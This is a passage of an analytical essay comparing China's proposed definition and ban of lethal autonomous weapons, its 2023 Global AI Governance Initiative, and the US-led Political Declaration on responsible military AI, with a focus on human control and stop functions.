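The gun is the easiest case. According to the *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, delegates at the April session discussed whether such guns belonged in the talks at all, and heard a presentation on an existing system against rockets, artillery and mortars. Automation gives that system the necessary speed, and an operator can intervene. In 2022 China asked the GGE to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from those aimed at people. The gun would fall on the less worrying side of both distinctions, though China did not say what rules should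 follow from them. The doubt is whether the crew has time to notice a mistake. If a missile flies at 300 metres a second and the gun opens fire at three kilometres, they have ten seconds, and less if the object is an aircraft that strayed close to the ship.

If the enemy jams the loitering munition's link in flight, nobody can suspend it, so it no longer meets China's condition of suspension "at any time" and no longer counts as acceptable. It does not count as unacceptable in China's sense either, because it still searches only for tanks. In 2018, some delegates were content with intermittent communication links, a standard that this munition could meet more easily.

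The drone has at most three of the five characteristics, so the proposed ban does not cover it, but it also fails the test for acceptable weapons. China gives no rule for weapons in neither category. A government that opposes the drone could cite the requirement that acceptable weapons always remain under human control, while one that wants to build it could point out that it is not on the prohibited list. A timer or self-destruct device would end the drone's operation without a person deciding to end it at that moment. Delegates in 2018 discussed whether weapons with such devices belonged in their talks, and China's two papers do not answer the question.

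### How a stop function takes a weapon out of the ban

China's proposed ban would not cover the loitering munition even if engineers deleted its tank profile, so that it attacked anything warm that moved, and installed software that kept learning in unpredictable ways. The munition would then be lethal, indiscriminate and evolving, but if it kept its abort link, an operator could still terminate the operation. The ban covers only weapons that have all five characteristics.

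More autonomy would not change this result, because the criteria are cumulative. A weapon must meet all of them to be banned, however clearly it meets four. A weapon with a stop function therefore falls outside the ban, as would one with a blank warhead.

The munition would still fail the test for acceptable weapons because it cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, and a commander who used it would break humanitarian law even without a new protocol.

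China also does not say how well the stop function has to work. The criterion for a ban is that "there is no way to terminate the operation". An operator with one abort button and a hundred munitions has a way to terminate each of them, though probably not in time. The condition that people can suspend an acceptable weapon at any time is more demanding and could be tested, but China proposes no test. In 2018 the GGE discussed the "stop button" as a possible characteristic of LAWS, and the chair's summary listed it among the matters delegates could leave for later.

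### The objection that the ban covers almost nothing

The news site Breaking Defense wrote in November 2023 that China's definition allowed it to claim support for a ban that would not cover "the vast majority" of the autonomous systems any military might seek to build. Kania had similarly argued in 2018 that a ban on weapons with those characteristics could be symbolic and would implicitly legitimise semi-autonomous weapons, and even fully autonomous ones that lacked one of the characteristics.

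A government could give up a weapon with all five characteristics without changing its plans. No commander has an obvious use for a weapon that kills regardless of target, since it would also attack the army that launched it. Armies want to be able to call off an attack when the situation changes, and they run tests to make sure their weapons behave as expected. Humanitarian law also prohibits killing regardless of target, so this criterion limits the ban to weapons that armies could hardly use lawfully anyway.

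China's armed forces have used a much wider concept than its diplomats. Kania cites their 2011 dictionary of military terms, which defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. All three weapons in the table could meet that definition, depending on how much AI their software contains. The wider definition does not prove that the diplomats were insincere, since a ban only needs to cover the part of a technology that states should give up.

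Kania also suggested that China's motive might be to put pressure on the United States and other countries where public opinion has more influence over the armed forces, though she cited no Chinese official for this. She doubted that the Chinese military would want fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, because the technology was immature and Chinese commanders value centralised control. If she was right, China would give up little under the ban it proposed, but its proposal would also be believable.

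### The case for a narrow ban

In 2022 China argued for keeping the discussion of LAWS narrow, because the underlying technology also has civilian uses and a broader discussion raises more concerns and disagreements, which makes a result harder to reach. It also argued that autonomy in some parts of an attack does not necessarily make the effects indiscriminate, so general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defence and even their right to use the technology peacefully. A drone that only gathers intelligence, for example, may be highly autonomous without raising humanitarian concerns.

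The protocol on blinding lasers supports this argument. It covers only lasers designed to blind, and armies have kept lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, even though these can damage eyes. States could agree to it partly because they had to give up so little. A ban on weapons that evolve beyond human expectations might similarly forbid them before any army depends on them.

It is less clear that the narrow core would win consensus. In September 2026, at a meeting to prepare the CCW's review conference, Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for any additional restrictions or prohibitions, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. One such objection is enough to block a protocol, however few weapons it covers. By then, China's list had been before the GGE for eight years. Russia's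 objection weakens China's argument but doesn't refute it, because a wider ban would presumably face more objections.

A second defence of the paper is that China asks for more than the ban. It wants states to reduce the risks of acceptable weapons and to regulate different kinds differently. It repeats the 2021 requests for restraint in research and for human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life. It says people who develop or use the weapons "must receive comprehensive and systematic training" and observe ethics and the relevant laws. China also proposes that countries exchange experience through case studies and scenario workshops, and write ethical norms first because the technology is changing quickly.

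These duties would apply to far more weapons than the ban, including the warship's gun. Their weakness is that countries decide on measures "based on their own national situation". One state could require a day of training and another a year, and both could claim to comply. In 2026, Russia similarly wanted to leave the forms and methods of human control to individual states.

The strongest part of the 2022 paper is its test for acceptable weapons. If states applied it as a minimum standard, they would have to give up drones that cannot be recalled and find a solution for munitions whose links are jammed. China has not proposed making the test binding.

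### The definition since 2022

China's later paper to the treaty's parties, *Working paper* (2025), dated 27 November, neither repeats nor revises the list of five characteristics. It supports the CCW as the most appropriate forum for LAWS and calls for a balance between military security needs and humanitarian concerns. It names the 2021 paper and one on AI ethics as examples of China's earlier contributions.

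Meanwhile the GGE worked on its own description of LAWS. The chair proposed a draft text in 2024 and revised it over the next two years. The description, in paragraph 25, remained one of the hardest parts of the text. In August 2026 the chair devoted part of an informal consultation to it and then put it first on the agenda of the final session, as he explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). China's clearest known contribution to the description is its insistence on the word "lethal". This matches the first item on China's own list and its 2022 argument that the CCW was never meant to prohibit all conventional weapons.

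Hours before the group adopted its report, the chair explained for the record how to read paragraph 25. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, so a weapon is judged by what it can do rather than by its purpose or primary function. He added that a weapon can fit the description even when people chose the class of targets, if the weapon itself determines which objects in that class to attack. Under this reading, the munition that picks its own tank and the drone that cannot be recalled would probably both count as LAWS, although China would ban neither. An abort link would probably not change this for the munition, since it could still attack without anyone intervening.

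China did not block the report, and at the preparatory meeting later that month it welcomed the report's adoption. This does not show that China has abandoned the five characteristics. The chair called paragraph 25 a "working characterization", and Turkey noted before the adoption that the paragraph was descriptive and did not prejudge later understandings. China can also accept a wide description of LAWS and still want a narrow ban, because its 2022 paper had already separated the weapons that states should discuss and regulate from the few they should prohibit.

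At the same preparatory meeting Austria used almost the same vocabulary as China. It called for a protocol "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable" and said that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. Austria would presumably consider the drone that cannot be recalled unacceptable, whereas China's proposal would let an army keep using it.

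## The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023

China submitted its earlier papers on military AI and autonomous weapons to a treaty body in Geneva, but the Global AI Governance Initiative had a much larger audience. President Xi Jinping announced it on 18 October 2023 in his opening speech at the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure and investment programme. The Initiative is mainly about civilian AI. It has one sentence on military AI and one clause on human control, in different paragraphs.

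On the day of the speech, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the Initiative's core components as AI for the good of humanity, equality between countries, risk testing, a UN institution to govern AI, and help for developing countries (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The spokesperson wanted AI to be "controllable" but did not mention armed forces or human control.

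Five days later Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text to all member states, in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*. Circulation makes a text an official document of the General Assembly but does not require the Assembly to debate it or vote on it. Zhang listed the text under five agenda items, which cover information technology for development, science and innovation, information security, biological weapons and cybercrime, according to the UN General Assembly's *Agenda of the seventy-eighth session of the General Assembly* (2023). The agenda also had items on the CCW and on the role of science and technology in disarmament. Zhang did not list the text under either of them, although the First Committee took up its first resolution on LAWS that autumn.

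### One sentence on military AI

The English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) has fewer than a thousand words, in three introductory paragraphs and eleven proposals. Military AI comes at the end of the third proposal, after a call to stop terrorists and criminal groups from misusing AI. There China asks "all countries, especially major countries" to adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" to researching, developing and applying AI in the military field.

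The Initiative's call for a prudent attitude is hard to check because it contains no rule for testing a government's claim that it fielded a new autonomous weapon prudently. The wording comes from China's 2021 position paper, which also asked states not to seek absolute military advantage and said that relevant weapon systems must be under human control. The Initiative repeats neither point. It calls for respect for "the relevant international laws" but does not name humanitarian law.

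The Chinese government counts China among the "major countries". Its 2026 white paper on global governance, which CGTN published, describes China as "a responsible major country". The sentence therefore applies to China's own armed forces as well as to those of the United States.

Xi was speaking at a forum on trade and development, and China had already set out its views on military AI in detail two years earlier, so a single sentence on the subject was perhaps enough. It at least brought military AI into a text that the president himself announced.

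### Well-being in one proposal, control in another

The first proposal calls for a people-centered approach, in which AI should increase "the wellbeing of humanity" while "ensuring social security", which probably means public safety rather than welfare payments, and respecting people's rights and interests. It also covers climate change and biodiversity, but does not discuss who directs a machine. The 2026 white paper's section on a people-centered approach covers poverty, public health and cultural exchange.

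The Initiative does not link the phrase "people-centered" to control, but others have. In October 2023, shortly before the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, an ICRC participant wrote that China's people-centered approach had "connections to" the ICRC's own human-centred approach. That approach focuses on keeping human control and judgment in armed conflict, according to the ICRC's *A humanitarian perspective on military AI*. China's 2025 document on military AI also makes the link, putting control of weapons under the people-centered heading.

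Human control appears in the fifth proposal. China first calls for a system that tests AI according to its level of risk. It then says that "R&D entities" (companies and institutes that do research and development) should make AI more explainable and predictable, improve their data and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The aim is AI that people can review, monitor and trace. Similar requirements might apply to civilian software, such as banking systems.

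### Where the control clause came from

Most of the fifth proposal's second sentence comes from a paper on AI ethics. Li Song submitted the paper to the annual meeting of the CCW's parties on 16 November 2022, according to Xinhua (2022). The CCW was an unusual place for it, since most of the paper is about privacy, bias, data quality and ethics reviews. But the paper does touch on defence. According to China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, China says the misuse of AI may affect "the building of national defense", among other things.

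The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) calls on governments to require R&D entities to keep AI "always under the control of humans". The Initiative leaves governments out of this clause and addresses the R&D entities directly. This matters for weapons because the customer is usually a government. Under the 2022 wording, a defence ministry would have had to demand controllable software from its suppliers, who under the 2023 wording should provide it whether or not the ministry asks.

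In February 2023 China published *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper*, which explains Xi's broader programme on international security. AI is the fifteenth of its twenty priorities for cooperation. There, China cites its papers on military AI and ethics and offers to promote an international mechanism "with broad participation", but does not mention human control.

Zhang spoke much more directly about weapons on 18 July 2023, when the Security Council discussed AI. In the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), he called on the international community to ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur" and wanted humankind to be able to press "the pause button at critical moments". China's own English version, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, uses "stop button", which makes more sense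 for a munition in flight. Later in the speech he asked countries not to use AI to seek military hegemony and to avoid misusing AI weapon systems.

Taken literally, "autonomous machine killing does not occur" goes further than China's papers on LAWS. It would rule out the drone that nobody can recall, which China's proposed ban does not cover. But Zhang called his points "preliminary observations" and defined none of these terms, so the sentence is weak evidence of a change in policy. The Initiative, issued three months later, contains no similar statement.

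| Date | Text | What people should control | Who should ensure this |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Position paper on military AI | "Relevant weapon systems" | Presumably countries |
| November 2022 | Paper on AI ethics | AI | R&D entities, at the demand of governments |
| February 2023 | Global Security Initiative concept paper | No control clause | – |
| July 2023 | Statement to the Security Council | AI in general, with a ban on "autonomous machine killing" | The international community |
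| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | AI | R&D entities |

### Does the clause cover weapons?

The Initiative's control clause refers to "AI" and makes no exception for armies. The Initiative also mentions military AI two proposals earlier, so China knew that the text covered the subject. A company that trains a loitering munition to recognise tanks is an R&D entity in the ordinary sense, and so is a military research institute. China had already made almost the same demand to the parties to a weapons treaty.

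The arms control department of China's Foreign Ministry also lists the Initiative among its positions in *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, together with the 2025 document on military AI. This is weaker evidence that the Initiative covers military AI, because the list also includes a plan for building AI capacity in developing countries. The list shows which department handles AI diplomacy more than what each text covers.

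One argument against the wide reading is that China asks nothing of armed forces in this clause. Engineers can give the munition an abort link, but a commander decides whether to launch it where the enemy will jam that link. China also did not reuse the clauses about weapons from its 2021 paper or its 2022 paper on LAWS.

In civilian use, human control also means that people should be able to correct or shut down an AI system that behaves in ways they did not intend. Xi has since used similar language about AI in general. In 2026 he called for measures "to forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research institute that warns of AI escaping human control.

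The Initiative's clause on keeping AI "always" under human control probably applies to weapons, but only at the design stage. On a strict reading, a company should not build a munition that has no radio link, because its AI would not meet that standard. On a looser reading, careful testing and a timer would be enough. Neither reading includes instructions for commanders.

Some analysts have read more into the Initiative than its text supports. Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that it "stresses human oversight in military applications". His description combines points that China made in two separate sentences. Mako is sceptical of China's position overall, so he had no reason to present the text favourably.

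### How officials have used it for military AI

Six weeks after Xi's speech, a journalist asked the defence ministry about reports that China and the United States might agree to limit unsupervised military use of AI. Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI* gives Wu Qian's answer in Chinese and English. Wu began with the Initiative, went on to China's papers on military AI and ethics, and repeated the call for prudence. He said only at the end that weapon systems should always be under human control, and he did not attribute that demand to the Initiative. The English version translates his "always" as "absolute human control", as does Jiang (2023) in *China's Defense Ministry calls for 'prudent and responsible' approach to AI*. "Absolute" suggests that people must control every function of a weapon, which Wu did not say.

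The clearest evidence of how Chinese officials see the Initiative comes from the English version of *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The document cites the Initiative only for the "prudent and responsible" sentence. It also reuses the Initiative's wording on risk testing, "agile governance" and tiered management without citing it, but presents it as advice on military AI. It does not reuse the control clause, which is in the sentence right after that wording in the Initiative, and instead takes the clause on "relevant weapon systems" from the 2021 paper.

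This suggests that the drafters did not see the Initiative as their text on weapons control. It does not prove that they thought the general clause excluded weapons, since anyone writing about weapons would prefer the more specific wording. In March 2026, Jiang Bin also spoke of "relevant weapon systems", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

A later statement also supports the wide reading. Ma Zhaoxu, the executive vice foreign minister, told a Security Council debate that AI must remain under human control, and he linked this to preventing lethal autonomous weapons. His exact words are uncertain because the account comes from *China pushes global action on AI lethal autonomous weapons*, an article on the cryptocurrency site CoinGeek that relays a Turkish news agency's report. If the account is accurate, a senior diplomat applied the general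 principle directly to weapons.

Chinese officials have relied most on the sentence about prudence. A Chinese delegate repeated it at the Seoul summit in 2024, according to Global Times. The Foreign Ministry also cited the Initiative when asked about that summit.

### "Exclusive groups" and the chip controls

In the fourth proposal, China says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". It also opposes creating barriers and disrupting the AI supply chain "through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

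The day before Xi's speech, the United States tightened its export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, linked them to China's military modernisation and claimed they had a "clear focus on military applications". China's Commerce Ministry condemned them on 18 October. The same day, *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023), in the state-run Global Times, contrasted Chinese openness with an American "blockade".

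The timing was convenient, but the new controls cannot explain the wording, because China had said similar things before. It had objected to technology barriers in 2021 and opposed "exclusive groups" in the ethics paper of November 2022, about six weeks after the first version of the chip controls. In July 2023 Zhang complained to the Security Council about "exclusive small clubs". In the UN record he blames "certain developed countries", but China's own English version has "a certain developed country", which can only mean the United States.

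The Initiative does not address the American argument for restricting chips, which is that they can train military as well as civilian models. A right of all countries to develop and use AI, with no exception for military use, would leave little room for such controls. A government that believes the controls keep dangerous weapons from spreading would have to give up the controls or ignore the proposal.

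The clause on exclusive groups also applies to rules that allies write for military AI, though less directly, because it covers groups formed "to obstruct" other countries' development and an agreement to test weapons carefully does not do that. The ninth proposal is more relevant to such rules because it calls for "wide participation and consensus-based decision-making". A rule that a few allies draft and then offer to everyone else does not meet that standard, even if its content is harmless. In the last proposal, China supports discussions at the UN on an institution to govern AI. Ma Jihua, a Chinese industry analyst, told Global Times that countries should not be "forced to abide by rules set by others".

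China also has a practical interest in consensus, because it gives every government the power to block a text, as has happened in the CCW. Consensus protects smaller states from having rules imposed on them, which may be why the argument for it appeals to developing countries.

The complaint about exclusive groups does not fit Washington's proposed Political Declaration if "exclusive" means that some countries cannot join. Right after Zhang's speech in July 2023, the American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, invited all UN member states to endorse the Declaration. The complaint has more force if "exclusive" means that a few countries wrote the text, but China had also written its Initiative before asking other countries to support it.

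## The US-led Political Declaration of 2023

The United States presented its Political Declaration on 16 February 2023, eight months before Xi announced China's Initiative. The same day, the REAIM summit in The Hague ended with a call to action, which China endorsed. The declaration and the call to action are both about "responsible" military AI, and later reports sometimes confuse them, which can give the false impression that China signed the declaration or rejected the call to action.

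### The call to action, which China endorsed

The REAIM (2023) call to action is a four-page text with 25 points. In most, the signatories only recognise a problem, welcome an effort or invite others to act. Their firmest promise is to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when armies use AI. This is close to China's 2021 principle that humans bear final responsibility.

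The signatories called for "human oversight" rather than human control of weapons, bearing in mind "human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". An army could take the mention of these limitations as a reason to slow a machine down until people can follow it, or as an admission that a crew cannot really supervise a gun that has ten seconds to stop a missile. The text does not address stopping a weapon after launch.

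China endorsed the call even though one of its 25 points fits poorly with China's own position. In that point, the signatories recognise that an army that adopts AI too late may suffer "a military disadvantage", while one that adopts it too early may cause inadvertent harm. In 2021 China had warned only against premature use, and it had asked countries not to seek absolute military advantage.

*Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), gives the number of signatory states as 57, while Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* gives it as more than 60. Courthouse News reported 60 signatories and another twenty states that had attended but not signed by the end of the summit.

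The signatories also did not define "responsible". The Dutch government (2023) announced a Global Commission that would, among other things, work out how states can develop and use military AI responsibly. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, thought the summit's statement was too weak, because states could develop military AI as they liked "as long as they can say it is 'responsible'".

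### Tan Jian's speech

Tan Jian, China's ambassador to the Netherlands, led the Chinese delegation. The fullest account of his speech is a Xinhua report that the Indian news agency IANS carried as *China attaches great importance to AI security governance* (2023). Tan said China opposed seeking absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI. He wanted the UN to be "the main channel" for governing AI, with a stronger voice for developing countries, and he objected to man-made barriers in science and technology.

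Most of this came from the 2021 position paper. The preference for the UN was more specific, since the 2021 paper refers to "multilateralism" and "a universal international regime" but does not mention the UN. Xinhua's report mentions people's well-being and human dignity but not human control.

The call to action contains neither of Tan's main demands, as it does not mention the UN and has no clause against seeking military advantage. China endorsed the text without the provisions it had just asked for, which matters for judging why it did not endorse the Political Declaration. CGTN's *China urges unity of all nations for 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023) covers Tan's speech and the American proposal, but includes no comment from him on the proposal.

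### What the Declaration asks of armies

Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, presented the Declaration and said the United States was "open to engagement with any country that is interested in joining us". Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the first version, which had twelve statements, all beginning with "States should".

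Under the declaration, armed forces should adopt principles for the use of AI, lawyers should review whether a system's use will be lawful, and senior officials should oversee systems whose failure would have grave consequences. Each system should have "explicit, well-defined uses". Engineers should test it within those uses throughout its life, document how they built it and monitor it if it keeps learning. The people who use it should understand its limits.

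Applying the declaration to a loitering munition that recognises tanks would mean writing down that it was built for open country and testing it there. If the army wanted to use it over villages with tractors, that would be a new use and would need new tests. No part of China's 2021 paper, including its control clause, has a testing rule this concrete.

The Declaration covers much more than weapons. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that the term "military AI capabilities" includes systems for payroll, recruitment and intelligence, and programs that help commanders make decisions. Steene is a Pentagon official who worked on the text, and Jenks advises the US Army on the law of war, so their commentary is sympathetic, but it is the best guide to what the drafters meant.

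Much of the content came from existing Pentagon rules. According to Steene and Jenks, the measure on unintended bias follows one of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and its directive on autonomous weapons is a model for the reviews by senior officials. In written answers to journalists in March 2023, the U.S. State Department (2023) also said the Declaration built on existing American policy. It said the United States had committed to all the practices and had published how it was carrying them out. Endorsing the text therefore required Washington to change very little.

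The State Department described the Declaration as separate from the GGE's talks, which concern only weapons. It also said that this was not the right time to negotiate a treaty on LAWS, because states still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing. A week after the launch, 33 Latin American and Caribbean countries had called for urgent negotiations on such a treaty. In *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), the Arms Control Association, an American group, called the plan a positive signal but an inadequate response to the risks.

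### The revision of November 2023

On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. The relaunch followed on 13 November. The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) lists 45 endorsing states besides the United States, among them Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Four are African, and none is in Latin America or South Asia. China and Russia, both permanent members of the Security Council, are not on the list.

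By then the United States had consulted other governments and cut the list to ten measures. The removal of a sentence on nuclear weapons drew the most attention. The February version had called on states to maintain "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. That wording came from a paper that the United States, Britain and France had submitted to a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Jenkins said that many states had welcomed the sentence but that the subject needed more discussion, and that the United States removed it so that it would not become "a stumbling block for States to endorse". She did not name the states that had objected. There is no evidence that China was one of them, and a year later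 Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Some less conspicuous changes matter more for conventional weapons. The February text called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in developing and using military AI, while the November text calls only for "appropriate care". With the nuclear sentence also removed, the Declaration no longer contains the expression "human control" or "human judgment". It still refers to a responsible "human chain of command and control" and says that people who use a system should be able to make "context-informed judgments" about it.

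Steene and Jenks do not explain why the drafters dropped the phrase on human judgment. Human Rights Watch had challenged the United States in February to define "appropriate", and the GGE was still debating the same words. The November text is "without prejudice" to talks elsewhere, so the drafters may have wanted to stay out of that debate.

The requirement to be able to switch a system off also became weaker. Under the February version, states should design systems so that they can disengage or deactivate them. The November version lists this as one example of a safeguard a state might choose. The United States dropped a line about applying the practices to exports of military AI, but it added a warning about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking, and a request that states consider using AI to protect civilians better.

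### The Declaration and China's 2021 paper, clause by clause

| Subject | China's position paper, December 2021 | Declaration, February 2023 | Declaration, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment or control | "Relevant weapon systems must be under human control" | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care"; users trained to make "context-informed judgments" |
| Switching a system off | Efforts "to ensure human suspension at any time" | Systems designed so that states can deactivate them if they behave in unintended ways | Deactivation as one example of a suitable safeguard |
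| Accountability | The human as "the final subject of responsibility"; an accountability mechanism | Use within "a responsible human chain of command and control" | Unchanged |
| Legal review | New weapons must comply with humanitarian law; no procedure named | "Effective steps, such as legal reviews" | "Appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" |
| Training | "Necessary training for operators" | Training for people who use a system or approve its use | The same, with a warning about automation bias |
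| Arms racing | No "absolute military advantage"; prevent an arms race | Nothing | Nothing |
| Access to technology | Remove "man-made barriers"; all countries' right to technological progress | Discuss how to apply the practices to exports of military AI | Nothing |

China and the United States want much the same thing on accountability, law and training. China's phrase about new weapons and their "methods or means of warfare" resembles an article in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to review new weapons. China is a party to that protocol and the United States is not, so a request for legal reviews should not have deterred China.

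China's wording on human control is stronger than the Declaration's, at least if read strictly. Under the Declaration, a navy could field the anti-ship missile that has no data link if senior officials had reviewed it, engineers had tested how well it distinguishes a frigate from a tanker, and the crew understood its limits. China's clause, read strictly, would rule the missile out. If the clause is read loosely enough to allow the missile, the Declaration is stricter than the Chinese paper because it includes all those checks.

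The stop functions differ in when they apply and whether a human must do the stopping. China asks for human suspension for any reason, such as a school bus driving up beside a tank that is about to be attacked. The Declaration's safeguard concerns systems that show "unintended behavior", which does not cover this case because the munition is doing what its designers intended. The Declaration also does not require a person to intervene. Steene and Jenks give the example of self-destruct systems on space rockets, which react faster than a person could. A jammed munition that destroyed itself after straying outside its area would be a good example of the Declaration's safeguard but a doubtful example of China's.

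The Declaration covers more than China's principles do when software recommends a target and a person fires. If a program gives an officer a list of fifty houses that it has matched to enemy fighters, China's control clause probably does not cover the program, although China's request to train operators might. Under the Declaration, the army should test the program and train the officer not to approve the list automatically.

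China's clauses on arms racing and access to technology have no counterpart in the Declaration. Given its chip controls, the United States could hardly have endorsed a call to remove technology barriers, but it did not ask China to accept the controls either. None of the ten measures contradicts anything in the 2021 paper, so a government could endorse both texts.

Endorsing the Declaration would have required China to make promises that its paper does not contain. Endorsing states "will" implement its measures in their armed forces, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they are implementing the measures. They also agree to continue discussions with each other and to refine or add measures as they see fit.

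### No known Chinese statement on the Declaration

No official Chinese statement about the Declaration itself appears to be public. Wu Qian did not mention it in an answer on military AI that China's Ministry of National Defense recorded on 30 November 2023, just over two weeks after the relaunch. The question was about a possible agreement with Washington, so he had no particular need to mention the Declaration.

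China does not seem to have published a reason for not endorsing the Declaration, and the explanations in circulation come from others. The arms control department of its Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists seven documents on AI issued up to September 2025, and none concerns the Declaration. The list is incomplete, however, as it omits even the 2021 position paper, and it would not include a remark in a closed meeting or a short reply at a press conference.

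### Does Beijing object to the word "responsible"?

Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote in an email to Breaking Defense in November 2023 that China often resists endorsing "responsible" practices because it regards responsibility as "a politically charged concept lacking objective clarity". He also thought Chinese diplomacy was still focused on "rivaling and counterbalancing US efforts" to set standards for AI, especially military AI.

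China does use the word "responsible" when it discusses AI. It used "prudent and responsible" in 2021 and again in the Global AI Governance Initiative, and the call to action it endorsed in The Hague uses "responsible" more than ten times. In its 2025 document on military AI, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the 2021 paper as recommendations on "responsible development and use of AI in military domain", wording that resembles the titles of American texts. In June 2026 Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, told a UN meeting that the responsible military use of AI mattered for the security of humanity, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

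Zhao's claim was about "practices", however, which makes it more defensible. China mostly uses the word for an attitude that all countries should have. The Declaration turns it into a list of measures, so anyone can ask which governments have adopted them. The United States did so in March 2023, when the State Department's answers contrasted American transparency with "the opaque policies of Russia and China". A government that expects to compare badly has a reason to dislike the list, whatever it thinks of the individual measures.

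The Chinese scholars Zhu and Su (2023) made this argument in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a Tsinghua University report published five weeks after the summit. They wrote that the United States was presenting itself as the model of "responsible AI" to gain prestige in international rule-making. They quoted a Pentagon official who had told an American news site that China and Russia had not published procedures for ensuring their military AI was safe and reliable, and called the remark stigmatisation along ideological lines. They also conceded that American regulation was ahead of everyone else's, including that of US allies, and attributed this to the country's technical lead and greater experience of using such systems.

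Zhu and Su also noticed a wider change at the summit. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said there that arms control used to focus on weapons and technologies, and that recent discussions were more about which behaviour is responsible. Zhu and Su suspected that technologically advanced states might favour this approach to secure their lead before anyone limits equipment. That may be true of the United States, but China's own 2021 paper is also mostly about behaviour and does not rule out any weapon.

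The complaint about a lack of clarity is harder to accept as a reason for refusing the Political Declaration, because China endorsed the call to action, which is vaguer. If clarity had been its main concern, China should have preferred the Declaration, with its defined uses, tests and reviews. The complaint came up again in 2026, when *Beijing Daily* reporter Jin Liang cited doubts about the vague principle of "responsible use" to explain why China had not signed the A Coruña declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

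Rivalry over who writes the rules better explains why China did not endorse the Declaration. The Netherlands and South Korea, the summit's hosts, are both American allies, but they did not present their call to action as a general version of their own military policy. The United States did present the Declaration that way, and China presumably had no part in drafting it. If China had joined in November 2023, it would have entered a group of 46 states in which the United States and its allies had the most influence, and it would have accepted Pentagon practice as the starting point.

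China's endorsement of the call to action, which the United States also endorsed, rules out a cruder version of Zhao's argument, in which China refuses whatever Washington supports. It does not prove Zhao right, because the call also asked much less of its signatories. Zhao quoted no Chinese official and did not explain how he knows what Beijing contends about the word.

China's stated preference for the UN, which Tan repeated in The Hague, seems less important, because joining the Declaration would not have prevented China from working through the UN. Austria endorsed the Declaration in autumn 2023, in the same months that it introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on LAWS, and kept campaigning for a treaty.

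### Does China want to avoid limits on its weapons?

On the day of the relaunch, Amber Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* reported another explanation from analysts, that China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its options for military use. This fits the choice in The Hague quite well, since China endorsed the call to action, which limits almost nothing, but not the Declaration, which has specific measures.

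The Declaration limits very little. It is not binding, it prohibits no weapon, and most of its measures contain words such as "appropriate". Joe Wang, a former official of the State Department and the National Security Council, told Breaking Defense that it left "some wiggle room", which he regarded as an advantage. The United States endorsed it while planning to build more autonomous weapons, and 45 other governments apparently saw no threat to their programmes. On human control, endorsing it would have required China to promise less than it was already demanding of other countries.

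The argument is stronger if "limits" includes scrutiny. A state that has promised to release information about its measures will face questions if it releases none, and Chinese officials publish little about how the armed forces review and test weapons. But this burden is easy to exaggerate. Steene and Jenks explain that the auditing measure concerns a state's own defence personnel and does not require states to let outsiders inspect anything. Each government also decides which information is "appropriate" to publish.

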